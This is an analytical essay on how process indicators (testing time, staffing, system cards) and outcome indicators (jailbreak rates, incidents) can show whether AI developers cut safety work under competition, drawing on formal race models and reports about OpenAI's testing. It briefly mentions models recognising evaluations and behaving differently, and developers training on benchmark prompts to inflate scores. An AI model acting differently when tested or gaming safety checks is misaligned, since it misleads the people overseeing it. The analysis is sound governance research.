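# Process indicators and outcome indicators of declining AI safety

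## What the two kinds of indicator measure

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release, add safeguards against misuse and publish some account of both. They also compete to release first, which gives them a reason to cut that work short. Two kinds of indicator help show whether they are doing so. A process indicator measures what a developer does for safety or spends on it, such as how long it tests, what it documents and how many people it assigns to safety work. An outcome indicator measures how safe the resulting system is, in tests or in use.

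Process and outcome indicators can point in opposite directions. Suppose that a developer tested its last model for eight weeks and its new one for four, and that the new one did better in jailbreak tests. (A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as explaining how to make a nerve agent.) These two facts don't settle whether safety has declined. The developer may have automated its tests and done the same work in half the time. Or it may have tested for jailbreaks as thoroughly as before and dropped its checks for other failures, such as deceiving users. The shorter testing may also explain the better jailbreak result. If the result came from the developer's own testers, and they had half as long to search, they would probably find fewer jailbreaks even if the new model were no more robust than the old one. In that case, the result would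 not be separate evidence about safety, and the shorter testing would still be a reason for concern.

### Structure, process and outcome

The terms "process" and "outcome" come from medicine. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005; first published in 1966) describes three things an assessor can examine to judge whether doctors are giving good care. Outcomes are recovery, restored function and survival. Process is the care itself, including whether the doctor took a proper history, ordered the right tests, had grounds for the diagnosis and operated competently. Structure is the setting in which care takes place, including the equipment, the finances, and the qualifications and organisation of the staff.

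Donabedian regarded outcomes as the "ultimate validators" of quality, and his reservations about them were mostly practical. Many things besides medical care affect whether a patient recovers. Some results take decades to appear. An assessor also cannot tell from a high death rate which part of the hospital is at fault. Process measures have a narrower scope. They show whether doctors are applying existing medical knowledge, and they can do so while the patient is still on the ward. Their drawback is that someone has to decide beforehand what good practice is. This is probably a bigger drawback in AI than in surgery, because AI developers are still working out which tests matter.

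Staffing is a structural measure. AHRQ's *Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, a guide from a US government health agency, classifies the ratio of providers to patients this way, and the National Quality Forum's *Types of Performance Measures* (2015) does the same for nursing hours per patient day. The number of safety researchers at an AI company is also a structural measure. If there are only two categories, it belongs with process, because staff are something a developer puts into safety. But Donabedian kept structure separate because it is easy to count and its connection to process or outcome is often not well established. For example, a company can employ a hundred safety researchers and still overrule them. Assessors of AI companies now use a similar division, and one domain of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than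 commitments or processes".

Outsiders learn about process largely from the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Medical assessors relied on clinical records in much the same way, and Donabedian worried that they might be rating the record when they meant to rate the care. Some general practitioners practised well but kept poor notes. Other records were wrong. In one hospital, the pathologist had reported a uterine abnormality in 60 to 65 per cent of the relevant operations, but a second examination of the evidence put the true figure between five and eight per cent. Records still gave some evidence of the quality of care. One investigator whom Donabedian cites separated faults that could have been bad note-taking from faults that could not, and found that hospitals tended to rank similarly on both. By analogy, a thin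 system card is weak evidence of thin testing, and how much a reader can learn from a full one depends on how far they trust the company that wrote it.

### Outcomes in tests and outcomes in use

Test outcomes come from measurements under controlled conditions, while deployment outcomes come from real use and include misuse cases, accidents and the rate of harmful output in live traffic. Donabedian made a related distinction between the care doctors give and their capacity to give it, and he suggested that stressful or even invented cases might reveal weaknesses that routine work hides. Red-teaming applies that idea to AI models. People or programs act as attackers and look for failures, and the usual summary is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that obtain the forbidden output.

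A jailbreak score is an indirect measure of harm. Nobody is harmed when a red-teamer extracts a recipe for a nerve agent. Harm follows only if a person with bad intentions also finds a jailbreak, the answer is correct and better than what that person could have found elsewhere, other defences such as account monitoring fail, and the person acts. In medicine, the National Quality Forum calls this type of measure an "intermediate outcome", meaning a short-term result that contributes to the final one.

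A crude formula makes the gap visible:

expected harm = number of attempts × attack success rate × average harm per success

Red-teaming estimates the middle term, but halving that estimate need not come close to halving the harm. Suppose the success rate falls from 10% to 5% between two models, while real-world attempts rise from 1,000 a month to 4,000. Successful attacks then double from 100 to 200, and each may do more damage if the newer model is also more capable. Repeated attempts also narrow the gap between the models. An attacker who makes fifty independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.90⁵⁰, or about 99.5%, against the older model, and with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, against the newer one. These figures are only illustrative, because real attempts are not independent and a developer may close the account long before the fiftieth.

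Tests have a further weakness if the model can recognise them. This ability, called evaluation awareness, may change how the model behaves. Observers who sat in on doctors' consultations faced the same problem. Their defenders replied that doctors soon got used to being observed, and that any change in behaviour would make the care look better than it was. They meant the second point as reassurance, but overestimating an AI model's safety is the error one would most want to avoid.

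Deployment outcomes can be measured directly, but the counts depend on who is looking and how many people use the system. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, human editors vet each entry in the AI Incident Database, which improves the records but makes coverage slower and mostly limited to English. The OECD's incident monitor gathers news reports automatically in many languages and counts far more incidents. A rise in either count could come from worse models, more users or more press interest. Hospital outcomes pose a similar problem because some hospitals treat sicker patients than others. AHRQ recommends that analysts correct for the difference, but concedes that the methods are still developing. An equivalent correction for AI would require knowing how many people use a model and how many of them are attacking it, and the developer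 is best placed to know both.

### Leading and lagging indicators

Safety engineers often divide indicators by timing instead. Leading indicators change before harm occurs, and lagging indicators change only afterward. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), an influential guide for chemical plants from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes leading indicators as measures of "process or inputs essential to deliver the desired safety outcome" and lagging ones as those that show when a desired outcome has failed. HSE thought too many firms relied on counts of failures, and so discovered weak controls only through accidents.

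"Process" and "leading" are not interchangeable terms, and neither are "outcome" and "lagging", as Hopkins (2009) showed in *Thinking about process safety indicators*. The manager of a chemical plant can record what proportion of scheduled alarm tests took place, what proportion of alarms failed when tested, and how many failed when the plant needed them. Missed tests are a leading indicator and failures in use are a lagging one under almost any definition. Failures during testing are harder to classify. HSE's formal definition makes them leading, because a routine check finds them before any incident, but its distinction between inputs and outcomes makes them lagging, because an alarm that doesn't work is a failed outcome however it is discovered. HSE's guide has examples of both usages.

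A successful jailbreak by a red team, like an alarm failing a test, is an outcome of the developer's safety work that can be discovered before anyone is harmed. Process indicators can lag behind events. A developer may double its testing in response to a public scandal, and outsiders may not learn of staff cuts until long after the model is on sale.

Hopkins thought the labels mattered little. He cared whether the events happen often enough to yield a rate. He would count failures in use if they were common enough, and otherwise the nearest earlier step in the chain of causes that was. Whether events are frequent enough depends on scale, since an industry may have a meaningful fatality rate when none of its individual sites does. Low-level misuse of AI models is probably common enough for a large developer to count, but catastrophic misuse is too rare, and a year without a case would be very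 weak evidence that the safeguards work.

The table applies these distinctions to eleven indicators. The speeds are rough. Hopkins pointed out that managers can raise the number of safety activities by lowering their quality, and can do so in good conscience. Several of the process measures share this defect. It is one form of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people make it a target.

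| Indicator | Kind | Who holds the data | How quickly it moves | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing time before release | Process | Developer; outside testers know their own part | With each release | Automation shortens it at no loss; long testing may cover the wrong risks |
| Number of safety staff | Process (Donabedian's structure) | Developer; outsiders estimate it | Over months | A reorganisation changes job titles and nothing else; staff may lack authority |
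| Share of budget or computing power for safety | Process | Developer | Yearly or quarterly | "Safety" is an elastic label; the share can fall while the total rises |
| Contents of the system card | Process | Public | At release, or later | Readers may be rating the document rather than the testing |
| Outside testers' access before release | Process | Developer and testers | With each release | Two days of limited access can count the same as two months of full access |
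| Attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks | Test outcome | Anyone with access to the model | With each model or safeguard update | Developers can train against known attacks; new attacks are missing |
| Expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak | Test outcome | Red team and developer | With each release | Depends on the skill of a few people |
| Harmful output on standard test prompts | Test outcome | Anyone with access to the model | With each release | Ordinary prompts miss determined attackers; the model may recognise the test |
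| Harmful output in live traffic | Deployment outcome | Developer | Within days | Automatic detectors miss what they cannot recognise; the mix of users changes |
| Misuse cases that the developer detects | Deployment outcome | Developer, which publishes a selection | Weeks to months | Better detection raises the count |
| Publicly reported incidents | Deployment outcome | Public databases | Weeks to years | Follows press attention and number of users |

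In most rows, the developer holds at least some of the data and alone decides how much of that data to release. Nearly all the measures that any outsider with access to the model can take are test outcomes, which may be why public discussion relies on them.

### Three claims in a race to the bottom

The phrase "race to the bottom" is older than the AI industry. In American environmental law, it referred to the fear that states would attract mobile firms by offering what Revesz (1997), in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, called "suboptimally lax environmental standards". Revesz argued against the theory. Among AI developers, a race to the bottom means that safety effort or standards have fallen, that competition caused the fall, and that the new level is below what the same developers would choose without competition. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

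Even the first claim, that safety effort falls, depends on the unit of measurement. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes an economic model of such a race, in which each firm puts a smaller share of its resources into safety as more firms enter. But a developer whose budget triples can halve the share that goes to safety and still spend 50% more on it than before. Whether its effort has fallen depends on whether the safety work needed has grown with the budget.

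Competition could shorten testing, but so could better tools, a change of management, or a new model that differs little from the old one. A trend line can't distinguish between these explanations, but evidence about motive might. Engel (1997), in *State Environmental Standard-Setting*, surveyed state regulators for such evidence and concluded that many states relax their environmental standards to attract or keep industry.

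The remaining claim, that the same developers would have done more without competition, can be false even when the causal claim is true. For example, rivalry for cautious customers might first raise testing from four weeks to ten, and rivalry over release dates might then cut it to seven. Competition would have caused the fall, but the developers would still be testing for longer than they would have without it. The remaining claim therefore needs a baseline for what developers would do without competition. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) compare competing firms with the same firms acting together to maximise their joint profit, and they call it a race to the bottom when competition makes the firms deploy earlier than that. In their model, competition can also make firms deploy too late, because they wait for a rival's release to show whether the technology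 is safe.

None of the three claims implies that the lower level is worse for society. Revesz's word "suboptimally" does imply this, and much of his dispute with Engel was about that judgement. He argued that competition between states could well produce the right standards. She replied that states that relaxed their standards were unlikely to gain enough economically to make up for it.

A falling indicator alone is at most evidence that effort has fallen. Shorter testing is some evidence of this, though automation may have made testing faster. A worse jailbreak score is weaker evidence, because attackers may have improved while the developer worked as hard as before.

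## What theory says each indicator would show in a race

Social scientists have built formal models of AI races since at least 2013, mostly to study when competition makes developers careless. Most of these models describe how much safety effort a developer gives up to move faster. The effect on jailbreak test results or misuse counts also depends on how much safety each unit of effort produces.

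### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, while a team with an enmity of 0 considers it as good as its own.

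The result also depends on the number of teams, n, and on how widely their capabilities vary. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same s. A team that trims its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × enmity to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and trimming makes that victory more dangerous, at a cost of ε/n. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

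s = μ / (enmity × n)

or at complete safety if the ratio is above one. With μ and enmity both at 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and five teams choose s = 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and five teams choose s = 0.4.

A team that knows only its own capability cuts its precautions if that capability is low. If every team's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions when the runner-up is close behind. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with μ = 2 and an enmity of 1.

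| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Both patterns have exceptions. Extra teams can reduce the danger if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against four others. Public information can also be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low. With both at 0.5, the chance of disaster for two teams is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if they are private.

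The central variable, s, is a process quantity that stands for the precautions a team takes. But s is also the probability that the winner's AI works, so Armstrong and colleagues assume that effort and outcome are the same quantity. An observer could therefore measure either one and reach the same conclusion. The model gives a reason to expect effort to fall in a race, but it can't show whether a process indicator or an outcome indicator would detect the fall sooner.

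Some later models have a similar structure. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams choose between safe and unsafe development in each round of a long race, and unsafe teams risk losing that round's earnings if they are caught. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) comes closer to separating the two quantities. Developers in this model divide spending between safety and performance, and the resulting level of safety sets the probability of a disaster.

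### What later models change

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. A parameter they call decisiveness sets how much a small lead improves the odds of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, and the effect of information depends on decisiveness. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, and cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. In one case the paper plots, public information was more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness exceeded about 6. Below that, it was safer, contrary to the 2013 result for hostile teams.

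They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, which describes most new AI models fairly well. They also consider races in which both the winner's and the loser's safety matter. Each side then invests less in safety, because it bears the full cost of its precautions but shares the benefit. This version is probably closer to today's market, where several developers release models and any of them could cause harm.

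In both of these models, developers choose their precautions once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms continuously adjust their speed and respond to each other, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold each other to a safe pace. At intermediate levels, either pattern can persist. Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model because a firm that hides its progress can build a lead before its rival responds. Secrecy often helped in the 2013 model, but developers there had no chance to respond to each other.

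In the intermediate case, two firms under the same competitive pressure might race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Their safety effort could then fall suddenly even if the pressure stayed the same, and steady effort would be weak evidence that the pressure is absent.

More competitors usually mean more risk in these later models too, including the one in Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), the study behind the UChicago News account. In that model, the effect of extra resources on risk reverses at a critical market size. With few firms, a richer developer may spend more on both safety and capability, according to UChicago News. Beyond the critical size, firms race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value, because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part.

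Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows how the share of computing power spent on safety, a plausible process indicator, could miss a race altogether. Gan fixes this share at 5% for every lab and lets the labs choose how much of the rest goes to research on capabilities. In the main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance is about 6%. These figures illustrate a scenario (the 75% is an input taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group) and aren't estimates of the real risk. An observer tracking the safety share would see 5% in both cases, but one tracking calendar time would see the difference. In the model, racing is more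 dangerous because the labs have fewer months to build up safety knowledge, and each year of it cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

Gan finds that if each additional lab brings its own hazard, every lab may choose to slow down as the number of labs grows, but total risk still rises in the cases computed. Each company's process indicators would then improve while the industry as a whole became more dangerous.

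Competition can also raise safety effort. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models several firms that build products on one provider's technology and compete partly through their investment in safety. They generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. But competition also reduces the profits that pay for this investment, so more competition doesn't always increase it. Choi and colleagues model firms that may deploy too early or too late, and find premature deployment more likely when the firms' technologies are similar. Together, the models predict that safety effort will fall mainly when arriving first is very valuable, rivals are close, and customers don't reward safety enough to compensate.

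### A worked example

Suppose that the share of harmful requests that get through a model's safeguards is

share = exp(−a × e)

where e is the developer's safety effort and a is the productivity of that effort, or how much protection each unit buys. The numbers below are invented, but the form is a natural one. Gan multiplies the danger by a similar exponential of accumulated safety knowledge, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has an exponential safety function whose rate rises with investment, at a diminishing pace.

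A developer puts 10 units of effort into its old model and 5 into its new one. Better tools triple productivity, from 0.1 to 0.3. The number of harmful requests stays the same, but the new model is more capable, so each request that succeeds does twice the damage.

| | Effort | Productivity | Share that gets through | Damage per success | Expected harm per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 |
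| New model as released | 5 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.45 |
| New model, had effort stayed at 10 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |

An observer with process data sees effort fall by half, as expected in a race, and correctly concludes that the developer is doing less. But the new model gives away fewer forbidden answers than the old one, so it would be a mistake to infer a worse outcome from the drop in effort.

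An observer with jailbreak results sees the share fall from 0.37 to 0.22, which is a real improvement but is compatible with a race. The share depends only on the product of effort and productivity, which is 1.5 for the new model whether the developer puts in five units of effort at a productivity of 0.3 or fifteen units at 0.1. Test results alone therefore can't distinguish a developer that halved its effort from one that raised it by half.

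The gap between 0.22 and 0.05 is the protection that users lost because effort fell. Nobody can observe the 0.05, because nobody built that version of the model. Someone who knew both the effort and the share could estimate it, because under this formula doubling the effort squares the share, and 0.22 squared is about 0.05. The estimate depends on the formula being right, and real returns to effort might diminish faster than it assumes.

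Expected harm rises from 0.37 to 0.45 even though the test result improves. Any level of effort between about 3.3 and 5.6 would give the new model both a better jailbreak score and a higher expected harm than the old one. People tracking deployment outcomes might eventually notice the increase if enough of the harm came to light.

A developer with no rivals might also reduce its effort when its tools improve, so the old effort of 10 may not be what the developer would now choose without a race. Suppose it bore all the harm itself, paid a constant price per unit of effort, and chose 10 units for the old model because that minimised the sum of harm and cost. At the new productivity it would choose about 7 units if damage per success were unchanged, and about 9.3 if damage doubled. Better tools would therefore explain about three of the five lost units in the first case and less than one in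 the second. To judge whether effort has fallen too far, an observer also needs to know how dangerous the new model is.

The example treats effort and productivity as independent, but they may not be. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, which presents a model by Robert Trager and others, describes "risk compensation", in which safer technology encourages people to take more risk. Competing firms have a particular reason to do so. A breakthrough in safety research may therefore lead developers to build riskier systems until the benefit is gone. However, a developer that already pushes performance as far as it can has no further risk to take, so safety improvements reduce its total risk.

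Gan's results suggest that this offset is only partial. If safety knowledge builds up 25% faster and the labs keep to their old pace, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But in the model the labs respond by moving computing power into capability research, so the chance falls only to 66%. Fudenberg and Koh find, more hopefully, that faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain between two firms, although it never rules out a race. Theory doesn't settle whether better safety tools lead developers to put more or less effort into safety, so observers still have to measure that effort when the tools improve.

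### When a measure becomes a target

The discussion so far assumes that the observer only watches the indicators. If regulators, customers or journalists reward developers for doing well on an indicator, developers have a reason to improve it in whatever way is easiest. Goodhart's law describes the result. The British economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in the 1970s about monetary policy, where statistical relationships tended to break down once a central bank relied on them for control.

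In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explained one way this happens. They considered a worker with several tasks and an employer who can measure some of them better than others. The worker chooses how much effort to give each task, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total effort. A larger reward for one task then draws effort away from the others. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests didn't measure.

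Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that an employer should reward a measurable task less strongly when competing tasks are hard to measure. In some cases a fixed wage is best, even if one task has a good objective measure and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus. Prendergast (1999) gives the example of a baseball player paid per home run, who will try to hit one even when the situation calls for something else. In his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) cited the American bank Wells Fargo, where strong sales bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts.

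The earlier formula shows what this could do to AI safety. Suppose that a developer has 10 units of effort to divide between jailbreaks, which outsiders test, and deception of users, which they don't. Productivity is 0.2 for both, and both failures do equal damage. With five units on each, the failure rate is 0.37 for both. If public attention to jailbreak scores leads the developer to move to eight and two, the jailbreak rate falls to 0.20 and the deception rate rises to 0.67. The two rates now add up to 0.87, compared with 0.74 before. Total effort hasn't changed, the published score has nearly halved, and expected harm is almost a fifth higher. (These numbers are again invented.)

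A race makes the problem worse, because a developer short of time would first cut the work that nobody measures. In the example, it could reduce its effort from ten units to eight by taking both units from its work on deception. The jailbreak rate would stay at 0.37 while the deception rate rose to 0.55. Published scores could therefore hold steady early in a race, which seems to be one of the better reasons for watching total effort alongside them.

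A developer can distort a benchmark score in two ways, both of which also occur in schools. It can train its model to resist the types of attack in a standard test, much as a teacher drills basic skills. The model becomes safer against those attacks, but its other protections may weaken as a result. The developer can also train on the test's own prompts. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a geography teacher in South Carolina who gave classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her rating. Training on the prompts can raise the score without making the model safer. Testing with attacks the developer hasn't seen would detect this, but would only partly detect training against particular types of attack.

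Documents are probably easier still to distort. If assessors award points for each topic that a system card covers, a developer can earn them by adding a paragraph on a topic where it did little testing. Writing the paragraph takes far less work than running the tests. It may even take safety staff away from testing, which would raise the documentation score while reducing the testing behind it. Assessors can reduce the temptation by asking for details that only real testing produces, such as how many hours testers worked and which attacks succeeded.

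Outsiders can keep measuring safety under the multitask result, because the distortion comes from the reward attached to an indicator. An indicator that carries little reward should therefore stay informative for longer. Holmstrom and Milgrom also noted that an employer can encourage a task by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it. For an AI developer, safety work competes with getting to market first. Holmstrom cited BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico as a case where excessive incentives for output harmed safety. Weaker rewards for speed would favour all safety work, including the part that no indicator captures.

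### Showing that competition is the cause

Many people claim that competition is already reducing safety work. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, developers respond to rivals' breakthroughs with releases of their own, "often cutting short planned safety evaluations". Reports that OpenAI shortened its testing are consistent with this claim but don't prove it. To separate competition from other causes, an observer needs records of safety effort under both stronger and weaker competitive pressure.

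One source of variation is the timing of rivals' releases. Suppose a developer plans eight weeks of testing, a rival launches a strong model in week three, and the developer releases its own model in week five. If the developer wrote down its plan before the rival's launch, the plan shows roughly what it would have done otherwise. A single case could be coincidence, but a pattern across many launches would be hard to explain without competition. Surprise launches make the best evidence because developers may cut their testing ahead of a launch they expect. A new generation of chips or software might also produce the pattern by speeding up everyone's testing and releases at the same time.

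Another comparison is between developers under unequal competitive pressure. Suppose a company with a close rival shortens its testing from eight weeks to five, while a company with no close rival goes from eight to seven over the same period. Better tools would probably explain the week that both lost. The other two weeks are evidence of competition's effect if the two companies' testing times would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The same comparison could work within one company, between a flagship model and a specialised one with few competitors.

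This method requires knowing which developers are under the most pressure, and theory gives conflicting answers. In the 2013 model with private information, weak teams cut safety the most. When capabilities are public, the size of the gap between teams matters, and the leader cuts safety too if a rival is close. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't deploy a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. An analyst should therefore record both a developer's rank and its distance from its nearest rival, and check which of them predicts changes in safety effort.

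*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that laggards cut corners. Players chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. Unsafe development was faster, so the players who fell behind were presumably often those who had been cautious earlier, which makes their later behaviour stronger evidence. But the game was simplified, and a company has customers, lawyers and a reputation to consider, any of which might weaken or reverse the effect.

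There would be little real data, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and each has a few major releases a year. The comparison companies are also never fully insulated from competition. If one developer's safety cuts put pressure on the rest, all of them reduce their effort, and the difference between them understates the effect of competition.

Even with perfect data, there may be no single figure for how much of the risk competition causes. Racing labs in Gan's model go too fast because each wants to beat the others to a commercial prize and because each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. Removing the contest for the prize cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if each lab is first made to count all the danger it creates, the contest accounts for only 39%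 of the gap. The two causes multiply each other, so competition's share depends on which one the analyst removes first. It also depends on whether "without competition" means no prize for speed, with a 12% chance of catastrophe, or a common rule, with about 6%.

Evidence about motive avoids some of these difficulties. Engel asked state regulators why they had relaxed environmental standards, and an investigator could similarly interview AI developers' staff or read the internal messages in which managers set a release date. If a manager wrote that tests were ending early because of a rival's launch, that would be strong evidence that competition shortened them. Interviews years later are less reliable, because a manager who cut testing to save money may prefer to blame a competitor.

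## Testing time, staffing and documentation

Developers rarely publish how long they test a model or how many people they assign to safety. Most of what outsiders know about testing times and safety staffing comes from current and former staff. Documentation is public, so outsiders can measure it directly, and one group of researchers has done so three times since 2023.

### Testing time

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave people to assess its newest models to a matter of days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. They said testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources. OpenAI was then preparing to release o3, the model in testing, within about a week. Testers had up to six months for GPT-4, which was released in 2023.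 One source recalled that testers found dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 only after two months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are" (TechBriefly, 2025). OpenAI also said that it had automated some of its tests and could therefore allow less time for them. OpenAI does not deny in these accounts that testing had become shorter, and the dispute is over whether it had become worse.

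Eight sources is a lot for this kind of story, and at least one of them was testing o3 at the time. But people who think their company is careless are more likely to talk to a journalist, and readers can't tell how many of the eight had seen the whole testing schedule. The comparison is also based mainly on two models. GPT-4 may be an unusually high baseline, because it was a large step up from OpenAI's earlier models and its testers were still working out what to look for.

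The evidence that competition caused the cut is weaker than the evidence that the cut happened. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that, according to the newspaper's sources, OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The person testing o3 gave a slightly different reason, saying that demand for the technology had grown and OpenAI wanted it out faster. A company with no rivals might also hurry to meet demand. Testers don't usually set the release date, so they may be guessing at the motives of those who do.

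The sources also complained about OpenAI's choice of tests. OpenAI had committed to checking whether someone could adapt its models for purposes such as making a biological weapon. A proper check involves fine-tuning, which means training the model further on specialised material, to see how much it could help a determined misuser. This requires custom data, computing power and outside experts. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had run such tests only on older, less capable models. The Decoder notes that the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model from earlier in 2025, includes a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires such tests and that it follows best practice and documents what it does.

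This complaint is probably more informative than the number of days, because automation can shorten a test but doesn't explain why a developer didn't run it on its newest models. Readers can also check part of the complaint against OpenAI's own document, without trusting an anonymous source.

A former technical employee objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model still in training, and then released a later version. OpenAI maintained that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, or "near final" as City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* puts it. How much the difference matters depends on what changed after the checkpoint. A last round of training to make answers more polite would probably leave the earlier results valid, but a round that made the model better at using laboratory software might not.

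Windows Central recounts a 2024 report that OpenAI sent invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before its safety team had run the tests. "We basically failed at the process," a source said. If a company has fixed the launch date, even long tests may have little influence on the release. It would therefore be useful to record how often test results delayed a launch, as well as how long the tests took.

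All of these accounts concern models that OpenAI released in 2025 or earlier. They can't show how long it tests its models now.

### Why days are a poor unit

The dispute over automation can be put in rough numbers. Suppose that a model has a dangerous capability, and that testers working at the speed of 2023 would need 60 days on average to find it. If they are equally likely to find it on any day they are still looking, the chance that they find it within t days is

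chance of finding it = 1 − exp(−r × t / 60)

where r is how many times faster they work than the testers of 2023. At the old speed, 180 days of testing finds the capability 95% of the time and seven days finds it 11% of the time. If automation makes testers ten times faster, seven days finds it 69% of the time. They would have to work about 26 times faster for a week to be as good as the six months. (The 60 days loosely follow the recollection about GPT-4, but one discovery is a poor guide to the average.)

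Automation won't speed up every test equally. A program can run thousands of known attack prompts on a model overnight, but automation helps less when experts test whether the model will help with a real laboratory problem, or when outside testers need time to learn how an unfamiliar model behaves. A developer might then run all the automated tests and drop the slow ones, which would make its testing look very fast on average.

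Calendar days also don't measure how many people are testing. Forty testers working for five days do 200 days of work, while two testers working for sixty days do 120.

Testing time is also ambiguous when a developer tests checkpoints (intermediate versions of a model). If a developer tests checkpoints for eight weeks and the final model for three days, an outside tester who saw only the final model would report three days, while the company could truthfully report more than eight weeks. Two developers with identical schedules could therefore publish very different figures, depending on whether they count checkpoint testing.

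The pace of releases matters too. A developer that tests one model a year for 24 weeks spends as much time testing as one that releases eight models a year and tests each for three weeks. The shorter tests may be adequate if each model differs little from the one before, but a series of small changes may also add up to a large one that nobody examined as a whole.

A more useful record would give the hours people worked on the tests, the computing power used, the model version tested, and the tests repeated on the released model. Little of this is public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on what they disclose about their leading models. Twelve published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came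 out. Five named the outside parties they had hired to assess risks. Only IBM gave outsiders enough detail to repeat its risk tests. None of the one-line definitions of the index's 100 indicators mentions how long the tests lasted, so a company could score very highly without disclosing its testing time.

### Staffing

Reliable counts of safety staff are just as scarce. Wan and colleagues looked for an organisation chart of the teams that develop and release each company's leading model, and found one only at AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses. Even such a chart wouldn't necessarily show how many people work on safety. They also checked whether each company discloses how it divides computing power among its teams. OpenAI and Anthropic scored nothing on any of the nine indicators about computing, and Google and xAI scored only for disclosing whose computers they use.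 These four companies, among those most often described as racing, therefore published neither an organisation chart nor a breakdown of computing power by team.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power that the company had secured by then, over four years. The promise covered only that computing power, so if OpenAI's total had grown tenfold, the promised amount would have been 2% of the new total. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. OpenAI dissolved the team that month and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

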